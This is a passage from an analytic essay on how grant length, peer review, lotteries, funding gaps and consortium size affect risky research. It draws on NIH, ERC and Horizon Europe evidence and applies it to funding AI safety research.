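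The NIH and ERC results on novelty concern different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The NIH study covers scientists who already had a grant, and it measures novelty by whether they worked on recent combinations of topics. The ERC study covers applicants' work before they got any ERC money, and it looks for completely new combinations. Reviewers could easily like research on a newly popular topic and still distrust someone who is the first to try a strange combination.

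To find the effect of the grant itself, Veugelers and colleagues compared how the work of winners and losers changed after the competition. Established scientists who won did not produce significantly more novel work. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants who lost in the second stage, and partly because those losers cut back on novel research. The economists cautiously suggest that the losers had learned what panels don't reward. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, in *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, also find no increase in novelty when they compare ERC grantees with equally excellent applicants who did not win.

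Five years of generous ERC funding did not reliably make scientists more adventurous. One possible reason is that an ERC grantee has to win a new competition when the money runs out, so the grant may feel short by its fourth year, whereas an HHMI scientist can expect renewal. Established scientists may also have already had enough other money to do the novel work they wanted to do.

The size of the grant may have made the panels more cautious. Veugelers had reported that some panel members felt projects receiving such large sums could not be allowed to fail. In a reply to the study in Science|Business, the ERC's representatives acknowledged that judging feasibility can work against risky projects. They had removed that criterion from the first step of evaluation. If this fear of failure is common among panel members, a funder that doubles the length of its grants without changing how it selects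 them could end up with less risky projects.

The data end in 2013, and the ERC may have improved since then. It has also stopped describing itself as a funder of "high-risk, high-gain" research. According to Research Professional News' *ERC's changed motto may be a canny pitch to cautious politicians*, the ERC's president said the phrase had been meant to discourage conservative choices but was no longer fit for purpose.

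### Novel papers and early reviews

Earlier research using the same measure of novelty offers one explanation for the panels' choices. As Veugelers and colleagues summarise it, highly novel papers vary more in how many citations they eventually receive, and they are more likely than other papers to become highly cited. In the first years after publication, however, they are less likely to be highly cited. They also tend to appear in less prestigious journals and get less attention from their own field than from others. A panel of specialists who look up an applicant's recent citations will therefore tend to underrate these papers.

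The timing of the review therefore matters. Suppose a team publishes a novel paper in month 24 of a three-year grant. When the team applies for its next grant in month 27, the paper has had three months to attract readers. With a six-year grant, the team would apply in month 63, more than three years after publication. Some work comes out too late for any reviewer to see. In the NIH data of Azoulay and Greenblatt, 20.8% of the papers that acknowledged a grant appeared more than a year after its funding had ended.

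AI researchers usually post their papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, so readers can find good work within weeks. That should shorten the delay, though perhaps not by much for an unfamiliar idea. Other teams can use a new benchmark immediately and cite it whenever they do, but a new definition of safe behaviour may get little attention until someone proves something with it.

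Reading the papers would help more than counting their citations, but it takes time. ERC panels were so overwhelmed with proposals that they took shortcuts, according to *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk" proposals*, a Science|Business news report on the 2025 study. More frequent renewals would give panels even more to read.

### Staff who leave between grants

A project can also suffer at renewal even when the reviewers like it. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01 grants that NIH renewed, sometimes late. More than 20% of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 came with a funding gap of over 30 days. They linked the grants to university payment records and then to US tax data to track what happened to everyone the grants had paid. They compared people in interrupted laboratories with people in similar laboratories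 whose money arrived on time.

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that someone had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The chance rose 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs but did not change for faculty. The effect lasted at least five years. About half the people it pushed out of US employment seem to have left the country, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Among people who kept working in the United States, those from laboratories that had a gap earned 20% less than their peers.

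Gaps had no measurable effect on people in laboratories with several R01s. This makes it more likely that the missing money caused the departures, because if delayed laboratories had some hidden weakness, people should have left the ones with several R01s too. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. A laboratory doesn't know when, or whether, its renewal will come, so people may start looking for other jobs as soon as the money stops. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had already moved to a new job by the time the funding arrived.

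Spending records are consistent with this. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by 50% overall from three months before the delay to one year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

If each renewal independently carries a 20% risk of a gap, a project with three renewals has a 49% chance of at least one gap, compared with 20% for a project with one renewal. Longer grants also limit how many projects a crisis can delay in one year. Powers Health's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) describes delays that a government spokesman blamed partly on an earlier shutdown. If a crisis holds up every renewal due in one year, it affects about a third of three-year grants but only a fifth of five-year ones, provided the funder keeps paying the grants already under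 way.

This finding probably applies to AI safety better than the others do. A small verification team may depend on one or two people who understand its proof, and a replacement could need months to learn it. Companies also compete for people with these skills. An engineer who leaves a university for an AI company might well earn more instead of 20% less, which would make waiting for a late renewal even less attractive. Some of those people would continue to work on safety in their new jobs, so the field would not always lose their work. But a two-month gap that a funder regards as an administrative delay could still end the project.

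### Separating length from money and freedom

An HHMI appointment differs from an R01 in more than length. It brings prestige, a lenient first review and, by Ricón's estimate, about $1 million a year. Any of these could explain why appointees wrote more successful papers.

NIH's Pioneer Award helps a little to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of the freedom it gives. Winners get about $700,000 a year and a lot of freedom, but the award lasts only five years, much like an ordinary R01. An official evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. Overall, Ricón places the Pioneers about level with HHMI scientists, although the experts rated the HHMI papers somewhat higher. Both groups did better than the Pioneer finalists, who did better than similar scientists with R01s.

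On this evidence, carefully selected researchers with money and freedom can achieve a great deal within five years. But the winners were probably already stronger than the finalists, so the evaluation has the same weakness as the HHMI study. The award was also expensive. For the same money, NIH could have funded ordinary R01s that produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulations, more total citations. The Pioneers' advantage was in their most successful papers, which matters if a few breakthroughs account for most of the value of research.

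Canada had a better opportunity to learn how grant length affects research. Its health research agency used to spend about $100 million of its yearly $600 million on seven-year Foundation Grants, alongside ordinary project grants. It ended the Foundation Grants because of inequality in who received them, and Ricón could find no analysis of whether the longer grants had led to better science.

None of these comparisons varies only grant length. The evidence on gaps comes closest to isolating one effect of short grants, because everyone in that study had the same kind of award and only the timing of renewal differed. But those grants normally ran for four or five years, so nobody knows whether gaps do more or less harm to teams that face them every two years.

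Citations and patents can also be poor measures of success in AI safety. A proof that prevents a fault in one railway's signalling software may earn few citations and no patents, so a study like these would count it as a failure. The NIH scientists were on average 18.7 years past their final degree when a grant period began, and they had established laboratories and often other grants to support them. A young safety researcher with one two-year award has neither, so a missed renewal could have considerably larger effects.

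## Experiments with researchers and reviewers

An experiment that varied only the length of grants would be very expensive. The median grant at a large American research university is worth $300,000 over three years, and a convincing trial would probably need hundreds of them. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) instead asked professors what they would do with hypothetical grants.

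### Imaginary grants for 4,175 professors

The two economists emailed a survey to 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities. About 3% completed it, giving a sample of 4,175 active researchers in fields from medicine to history. Each imagined receiving a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. They could spend the money on any project but could not extend the deadline.

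The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The table converts the published estimates into the effect, in percentage points, of doubling a grant's length or its total amount.

| Change | Share choosing it | Twice the length | Twice the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
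| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Be more accurate | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these effects are statistically significant after adjusting for the ten comparisons. Professors cared less about speed when grants were longer or larger, and larger grants led them to expand existing projects. Myers and Tham also argue that small grants encourage new directions, but the evidence for that is weaker.

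The average effect on risk differed between people with and without tenure, a permanent university post. Doubling grant length raised tenured professors' interest in risky projects by about 7 points more than everyone else's. Combined with the average, this suggests a rise of roughly 4 points among the tenured and no rise among the rest.

These effects are small, and funders rarely double a grant's length or size. In 2015 NIH introduced a grant that was about 30% longer and 15% smaller than its standard one. By Myers and Tham's estimates, a change of that size would shift the professors' choices by about 1 point.

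In a second experiment, the professors said how much money would make a long grant as attractive as a shorter one. Myers and Tham fitted the answers to a formula in which a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years is worth *A*⁰·⁷⁷ × *D*⁰·²³. Under this formula, someone with $300,000 for three years would accept about $243,000 for six, giving up less than a fifth of the money to double the time. For a typical grant in the experiment of about $780,000, one more year was worth about $57,000.

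The professors may have cared little about grant length because they had other money. On average, they were sure of $430,000 over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. A safety researcher whose only funding is a two-year award would probably give up more money for a third year.

### Why real schemes show larger effects

These results could still be consistent with the Howard Hughes study, in which an appointment raised the number of highly cited papers by at least 43%, because the two figures measure different things. If highly cited papers are rare and mostly come from risky projects, a small increase in risk-taking could produce a large percentage increase in them.

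The survey also measured what people said they would do, with no penalty for a wrong answer. The error could go in either direction. Some professors may like to think of themselves as bold. Others have worked under three-year grants for their whole careers and may not be able to predict what they would try with seven years of secure funding.

I suspect the terms of the grant matter more. The survey varied length while holding the total amount fixed, so a longer grant meant less money per year. Someone offered $500,000 over ten years would have $50,000 a year, which is probably too little to employ a postdoc. In practice, longer grants are also larger, by about $500,000 for each extra year. If a funder doubled both the length and the total, the estimates in the table would add up to a 2-point rise in risk-taking. That is still small, but the survey's hypothetical grant also lacked the prestige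 and likely renewal of a Howard Hughes appointment.

The type of researcher matters too. Howard Hughes appointees were elite biologists who mostly had tenure or were clearly going to get it, and the survey found an effect on risk only among tenured researchers. Long grants may also attract applicants who already want to do risky work. Myers and Tham think this effect on who applies probably matters more than any change in how the winners behave.

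### Safety researchers without permanent jobs

Postdocs, doctoral students and staff on temporary contracts probably do much of the work on short safety projects. The survey included no students or postdocs, but 20% of its respondents were professors outside the tenure system, who may be the closest match. Longer grants increased their interest in risk even less than for other professors.

Myers and Tham suggest that people without tenure face career reviews too soon for a longer grant to matter. Suppose a professor wins a six-year grant to develop a theory of AI deception and hires a postdoc for two years. The postdoc has to start applying for jobs after about fifteen months, and the grant's last four years don't help her. She would be sensible to choose a problem that yields a paper in the first year, even though the professor can wait longer for results.

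A funder that wants untenured people to attempt long-horizon problems should therefore consider the length of their contracts as well as that of the grant. It could require the professor to offer the postdoc four or five years of employment, or pay her directly through a fellowship. Nobody has tested either idea in AI safety, and a long contract would not help much if her next employer only counted her papers. The survey does suggest that longer grants reduce the pressure to work fast, even for people without tenure. That could help someone building a proof, but it is less useful for testing a model that will soon be obsolete.

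### How reviewers score novel proposals

Researchers willing to try something new still have to get it past reviewers. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly selected proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or seeing each other's scores.

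To measure novelty, a librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and the researchers counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for the author's record, the topic and features such as length. This estimate uses the 689 reviews of proposals from inside the university, because the adjustments needed data on the authors.

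*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* attributes most of this penalty to the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. This pattern fits the contrasting NIH and ERC results on novelty.

Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read each proposal but not how novel it was. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. The penalty shows that reviewers dislike such proposals, but not whether they are wrong to.

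The evidence on expertise is stronger because reviewers were assigned at random. They scored proposals closest to their own field about 1 point lower than those furthest from it, probably because they noticed more flaws. In a broad AI competition, this could hurt a small field such as neural network verification if specialists review its proposals while generalists review everything else.

Scores were also noisy. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation, so two reviewers of the same proposal typically gave it very different scores. By a rough calculation, the average of two reviews would have a random error of about 1.6 points, while the proposals differed by about 1.3. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) nevertheless planned to cut its minimum from three reviews to two in December 2025, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*.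 The change should speed up decisions, but it will also make them more random.

### What reviewers do with disagreement

Many panels let reviewers see each other's scores before they finalize their own. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects scoring in two medical research competitions with 369 reviewers, 97 proposals and 761 reviews. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could then change their own.

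Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points, on a scale of up to 8 or 9, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to theirs. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The explanations that reviewers wrote in the second competition suggest that the cuts were larger because reviewers who saw lower scores then looked for weaknesses they had missed.

Suppose a safe proposal gets two scores of 6, while a bold one gets a 9 and a 3. Both average 6. If the reviewers then compare scores and move by the amounts in the experiment, the 9 becomes 8.24 and the 3 becomes 3.45. The bold proposal then averages about 5.85 and ranks below the safe one.

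The difference is less certain than it appears from those figures. Reviewers who had given very high or very low scores could not always see both kinds of feedback. Among the 430 reviews with middle scores, where both kinds were possible, the simplest comparison gives a fall of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. Other versions of the analysis give a larger gap. Lane and colleagues are probably right about the direction, but the effect could be quite small in an ordinary panel.

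Funders could also treat disagreement as a good sign, since a bold idea is likely to divide reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 scientists with NIH grants to act as the official making the final choice. The scientists ranked sets of four projects using real summaries and 30 invented review scores for each. A project whose average score was one standard deviation higher was 18 percentage points more likely to win. The same increase in disagreement, with the average unchanged, added 1.8 points.

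The scientists preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about, but this preference was only about a tenth as strong as their preference for high scores. It could still change close decisions. Two projects in the experiment had the same average score of 6.3, which put both near the middle of the ranking. Under the scientists' preferences, the one with more disagreement rose to the 63rd percentile and the other fell to the 44th. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed, or 10% if they used the preferences of people who knew the subject well.

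Carson and colleagues found no sign that low scores counted for more than high ones. This seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, but Carson's scientists weighed other people's scores, while Lane's reviewers reconsidered their own. Each project also had 30 scores, so one hostile review made little difference. Real panels have far fewer reviewers, and Carson and colleagues cite a study by Jerrim and de Vries in which a single negative review cut the chance of funding from about 55% to 25%.

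A separate group of 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could afford only three. They tended to drop the project that reviewers disagreed about most. But when the budget grew to five projects, they showed no preference for adding a disputed one. This suggests that tight budgets make funders more cautious and that extra money alone won't make them less cautious.

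Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of risk. Reviewers may disagree because a project could either fail badly or succeed greatly, or because one of them misunderstood it. These cases cannot be distinguished in the experiment. In addition, no real money depended on the choices.

### Lotteries

Several funders now use partial lotteries, in which reviewers reject weak proposals and winners are drawn at random from the rest. The British Academy has done this since 2022 for its small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that after four rounds, more people from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond) also found a rise in applications overall, with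 the largest increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

These results concern who applies, not whether the research became more novel. A lottery helps a novel proposal only if reviewers let it into the draw. If they score it more than 2 points too low, as they may have done in the medical school experiment, it could easily miss the threshold. A low threshold would let in more novel proposals, along with more bad ones.

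*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out another flaw in simple lotteries. Suppose three proposals pass the threshold and there is money for only one. Every reviewer gives the first a 9 and the other two a 6. A simple lottery gives the two weaker proposals a combined two-thirds chance of winning, although no reviewer prefers them. Funders can avoid this by using the draw only for proposals that reviewers can't clearly separate. Carnehl and colleagues see both advantages and pitfalls in lotteries and put more emphasis on grants paid in stages.

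### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies for a grant must also review some of the competing proposals. Astronomers first used it to allocate telescope time, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, compared it with an ordinary expert panel by putting the same proposals through both. The applicants finished in six weeks, while the panel took 13 to 14, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025).

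The two methods chose only some of the same proposals, according to Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*. Scores are noisy, so two ordinary panels might not have agreed much either. Applicants score independently, so nobody lowers a score after seeing a colleague's. But they are competing for the same money and could mark down strong rivals. Science|Business' *Asking applicants to review competing bids is efficient* warns that funders need safeguards against this.

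UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2025), Britain's main public research funder, used the method for early-career fellowships on how AI affects research, partly because the new field had few established reviewers. Some of the more theoretical areas of AI safety have a similar problem. The pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. UKRI (2026) chose the method again in August for a call on AI technologies and allowed team members other than the leader to review too.

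Faster decisions would especially help people on short contracts, who could apply for their next grant later, with more results to show. But UKRI also plans more reviews of whether to keep funding current projects. If those reviews penalise early failure, they could discourage exploration, as the threat of early termination did in the lemonade-stand experiment.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer choose a proposal for funding even if the rest of the panel disagrees. Feliciani explains in *Wildcard in the review panel* that each reviewer gets one per call and would normally use it on a promising proposal that the others are likely to reject. NSF has planned a pilot, and one of its officials told Science|Business that the ticket would give reviewers a discretion that its programme officers already have.

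This method deals most directly with bold proposals that one reviewer scores 9 and another scores 3, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it works. According to CoARA, the coalition on research assessment behind Feliciani's guide, reviewers use so few tickets that funders will need many years to collect enough cases. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that NIH give tickets to a random selection of its panels and compare the novelty and impact of what panels with and without tickets fund.

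*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) favours spending the money on proposals that narrowly missed out. That would be simpler and would help a bold proposal that fell just below the funding line. But it wouldn't help one that reviewers had marked down by 2 or 3 points, which only a determined supporter on the panel could rescue.

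## What publication and project records show about large teams

Many European calls are open only to consortia, so it matters whether larger groups do more cautious research. The best-known evidence uses the number of authors on each paper. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compared small and large teams across about 42 million scientific papers from 1954 to 2014, along with US patents and software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2019, covered more than 65 million works, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*.

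### The disruption index

Wu and colleagues used Funk and Owen-Smith's disruption index to separate work that opens a new direction from work that improves on an existing one. The idea is that later authors will cite a paper alone if it replaces earlier work, and will cite it along with the earlier work if it adds to it. The numerator of the index is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. The denominator is the number that cite the paper or any of its references.

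Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. It would be 1 if all 100 cited the paper but none of its references, and −1 if all 100 cited both. Papers above zero count as disruptive and papers below zero as developing. A developing paper can still be excellent, and some have reported work that won a Nobel Prize.

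Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most-cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten wrote highly cited papers 50% more often, but very few of the most disruptive ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

To test whether the effect arose because adventurous scientists prefer small teams, the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. Each extra author lowered the index by 0.00018 within one scientist's papers, compared with 0.00027 across all scientists, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. Controlling for the paper's topic hardly changed the within-scientist figure.

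A scientist who moved from a team of two to a team of twelve would lose only 0.0018 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect looks much larger in the study's main charts because they show each paper's rank. Most papers score close to zero, so a very small change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

### Longer reference lists and missing ones

The index also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example had reported the same discovery but cited many more earlier works. Ten of the 60 papers counted as citing it alone might also cite one of the extra references, and another 100 papers might cite only the extra references. The index would fall from 0.4 to (50 − 30)/200 = 0.1.

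Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that growing reference lists distort comparisons of disruption scores over time. The average *Nature* paper had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so researchers could easily mistake an effect of long reference lists for an effect of large teams. Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015. After they controlled for references, citations and year of publication, teams of 25 scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two, a difference the researchers regard as noise.

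The journal *PNAS* provided a cleaner test. From 2011 it published some papers in a longer, online-only format. These papers resembled its others in team size and citations but had 39% more references on average. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

Missing data can cause the opposite error. If a database has lost a paper's references, later papers can't be counted as citing them, so the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of papers with this score and no recorded references, and found that 93% of the original documents did have references. They were studying whether science as a whole had become less disruptive, and didn't test team size. But older papers'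 records have more of these gaps, and older papers also tend to have fewer authors, so the same error could make small teams look more disruptive than they are.

### What survives the criticism

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, has defended it in two replies. In the first, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu point out that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years. Small teams' papers take longer to get noticed, so their scores are too low when the window is short. When Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows of ten years or more, small teams again scored higher.

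Each side had made several defensible choices, so Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran all 320 combinations on about 108,000 papers from 2000 to 2005. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 69% of them. The 60 versions they considered most defensible compared authors with themselves, controlled for citations and used windows of at least ten years. Of these, 58 showed a significant disadvantage for larger teams and none showed a significant advantage.

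Even the largest of the 60 estimates was less than 2% of a standard deviation per extra author. On the average estimate, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation lower on disruption than a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth is 30% of a standard deviation. A funder looking for disruptive work should therefore care much more about who is on the team than about its size.

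Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the dispute in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until all team sizes had similar reference lists, and larger teams then scored higher on disruption. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

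Given one Nobel-winning paper and one ordinary paper, the new disruption index ranks the Nobel paper higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index. This is impressive, but Nobel committees reward important work whether or not it is disruptive, so the test doesn't establish that the index measures disruption.

The second reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* by Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), makes this objection using a Nobel-winning 1995 physics paper that extended another group's recent breakthrough from one kind of atom to another. The original index gives the physics paper −0.55, which seems right for a paper that builds on earlier work, while the new index gives it +0.61.

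Obscure references push the new index upwards. Suppose 100 later papers cite a study, and one of its references has only 10 citations. At most 10 papers can cite both, so the study's score against that reference can't fall below (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8, however much the study drew on that reference. A long list of obscure references will make almost any widely cited paper look disruptive, and larger teams have longer reference lists.

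Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. This supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers.

The evidence that large teams do more work that develops existing ideas has held up fairly well. Whether small teams are more disruptive depends on the measure, and the difference is very small on the original index. The finding that small teams use older and less popular ideas doesn't rely on that index, so most of these criticisms don't affect it.

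It is also doubtful how much of this applies to AI. In the original study, the main exceptions to the pattern were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences. The study's data on papers covered only journals, but AI researchers publish many of their most important papers at conferences. Nearly all the papers in Leibel and Bornmann's sample came from the natural sciences and medicine.

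Wu and colleagues also reported that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, that applicants may anticipate this, or that a team may feel bound to its proposed plan. All three explanations fit the evidence on peer review and renewal. However, the citation data ended in 2014, so these papers had only two to six years to attract citations. By Lin and colleagues' argument, that is too short to judge small teams fairly. If the result is right, a funder can't get the benefits of small teams just by giving ordinary grants to smaller groups.

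### Several universities in one project

The number of institutions is a better measure of a consortium than the number of authors, because a consortium's difficulties come from having several employers, locations and sets of priorities. Studies that count authors would classify twelve people in one building who write a paper together as a large team. They would classify a consortium of twelve institutions as small if its papers had three authors each, even if it published dozens of them.

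In their first study of research collaborations, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 projects that an NSF programme supported in 1998 and 1999. The study's abstract appears in *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from NESCent, an American research centre. Projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results, but projects that spanned more disciplines had no such disadvantage. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

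*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) covered the results of 491 NSF projects, including whether they produced new knowledge, created tools and trained students. Projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer results, and the lack of coordination statistically explained the shortfall.

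*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) draws on earlier research to list how distance affects a team. People have fewer informal conversations, share fewer assumptions and know less about what their colleagues are doing. Work takes longer, misunderstandings are more common and local duties interfere. In a verification project, for example, one university might write the specification and another the proof. If the first group changes a definition and mentions it only at the next quarterly meeting, the second could lose weeks proving things about the old definition.

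These studies have weaknesses. The first covers projects from the late 1990s, before video calls and shared online documents were common, and relies on results the researchers reported themselves. Universities may also collaborate mainly on hard problems, where a single university might have done even worse. Both studies show that consortia can be inefficient, but neither measured novelty, so they don't show whether consortia avoid unconventional ideas.

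The distinction between working across disciplines and working across universities is useful for AI safety. A project on safe trains may need a machine learning researcher, a logician and a railway engineer. If one university employs all three, the project can combine their skills without most of the difficulty of coordinating between universities.

Adding partners to a grant of fixed size leaves less money for each. The table divides a €4 million grant, the expected size under SAFEXPLAIN's call, equally among the partners over three years.

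| Partners | Money per partner per year | Pairs of partners who may need to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €444,000 | 3 |
| 6 | €222,000 | 15 |
| 12 | €111,000 | 66 |

In a consortium of twelve partners, each can probably afford one or two researchers, who also have to attend the meetings and write the reports. Real consortia divide their money unequally, and most partners work closely with only a few others, so the number of possible pairs is an upper limit on the number of close collaborations.

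### How the EU chooses consortia

Collaborative projects in the EU's Horizon Europe programme must normally include at least three independent organisations, each from a different country. At least one must be in an EU member state, while the others can be in countries that have joined the programme, such as Norway. Evaluators judge proposals on excellence, expected impact, and the quality and efficiency of implementation. They normally score each criterion out of 5, and a proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 overall.

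None of these criteria directly rewards having more than three partners, but a team can strengthen its case for impact by adding a company that would use the results and another that works on technical standards. Most proposals that reach the minimum score still get no money, so half a point can decide the outcome. This probably encourages applicants to add partners the research itself doesn't need.

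The criteria also allow novelty but don't require it. An original idea can score well for excellence but lose points because the team can't give a credible account of its impact or a detailed plan for year three. A team proposing to test an existing verification tool on three industrial systems can more easily provide both.

It is hard to tell from the EU's own evaluations whether larger consortia do better. The European Commission published its interim evaluation of Horizon Europe in April 2025, when many projects were still running and most long-term results could not yet be measured. The number of partners also varies with a project's subject and budget, so simply comparing large and small projects would be misleading. The Commission could learn more by comparing consortia of different sizes that won similar grants under the same topic.

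### The plan for 2028–2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme with a budget of €175 billion, about twice the €87.7 billion allocated to the current one. In *Opinion 02/2026* (2026), the European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to explain how it would apply the principle of excellence throughout the programme. The proposal doesn't explicitly mention excellence for the parts on competitiveness, society and innovation, which make up about 65% of the budget.

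Applicants would sign their grant agreements within seven months of submitting a proposal, rather than the nine that the EU's general financial rules allow. Meeting the new limit would save roughly two months on the current average, but the Commission already struggles to meet its eight-month target.

The plan would also change how consortia get paid. Under the traditional system, partners report what they spent and the Commission reimburses eligible costs, which leads to many mistakes. The auditors found measurable errors in 26 of the 99 research payments they checked for 2024, mostly because partners had declared staff costs incorrectly. The new programme would mainly use lump sums and other simplified payments, or payments that don't depend on costs.

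With a lump sum, the Commission and the partners agree before signing on a price for each work package, which is a defined part of the project. The partners get the money when they complete the work package and don't have to report their actual costs. Researchers told the Commission that this reduces paperwork and lets them concentrate on the science. Partners can still be paid if the research fails, because payment depends on doing the planned work rather than getting a positive result.

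Lump sums cause more trouble when the plan turns out to be wrong. In 2006 the auditors warned that lump sums suit clearly defined work packages but not ones that partners delay, partly complete or replace. Suppose a work package is to prove that a robot's controller meets its specification. After a year, the team finds that the specification allows dangerous movements. The team should abandon the proof and rewrite the specification, but it would have to either renegotiate the grant or finish a proof it knows is useless.

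In its new opinion, the European Court of Auditors adds that early-stage research can be hard to tie to milestones. It suggests that the Commission check whether payments not linked to costs suit most research spending. Its objection applies strongly to theoretical AI safety.

The proposed performance indicators wouldn't settle the question of consortium size either. The auditors say most of them count outputs, such as the number of companies supported, rather than results. A consortium with ten companies would score higher on that indicator than one with two, even if neither made any system safer.

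### What a single laboratory cannot do

Wu's team accepts that some experiments require one massive collaboration, including those at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. AI safety has less need for giant machines, but researchers may still want to share computing power, test data or software that no single university group could afford to maintain. Italy's recovery-plan partnership on AI pools such resources nationally.

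Access to real systems is probably a better reason. A university group can prove things about a small neural network on its own, but to test its method on a train, it needs design documents, sensor data and engineers who know how the train fails. A manufacturer may be much more willing to provide these as a paid partner with a contract than as a favour. It's hard to imagine one laboratory having access to all three of SAFEXPLAIN's industries. Cummings and Kiesler studied collaborations between universities, so we can't use the drawbacks they found to judge how useful an industrial partner is.

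Consortia can also train people. A doctoral student in a two-person verification group can learn from specialists elsewhere and may later find a job with one of them. This is part of the argument for EU networks such as TAILOR and ELSA, which connect AI laboratories across Europe. Some large formal verification projects brought universities and companies together, partly because few institutions had enough people who could write the proofs.

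Larger groups may also be good at combining ideas, up to a point. Wu and colleagues found that unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references became more common as team size increased to between eight and ten people. In still larger teams they became less common, eventually becoming rarer than in papers by solo authors.

James Evans, one of the original authors, told the University of Chicago that funders should act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts. The disruption index now supports this advice less strongly than it seemed to in 2019. There is still a good argument for it when nobody knows which approach will work, because ten independent groups can try ten approaches, while ten partners in a consortium usually have to agree on a few. A researcher trying to define deception by an AI system needs time and perhaps two colleagues to challenge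 her ideas. She would gain little from working with eleven partner institutions, and meetings with them would take up her time.

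## What public AI safety programmes have funded

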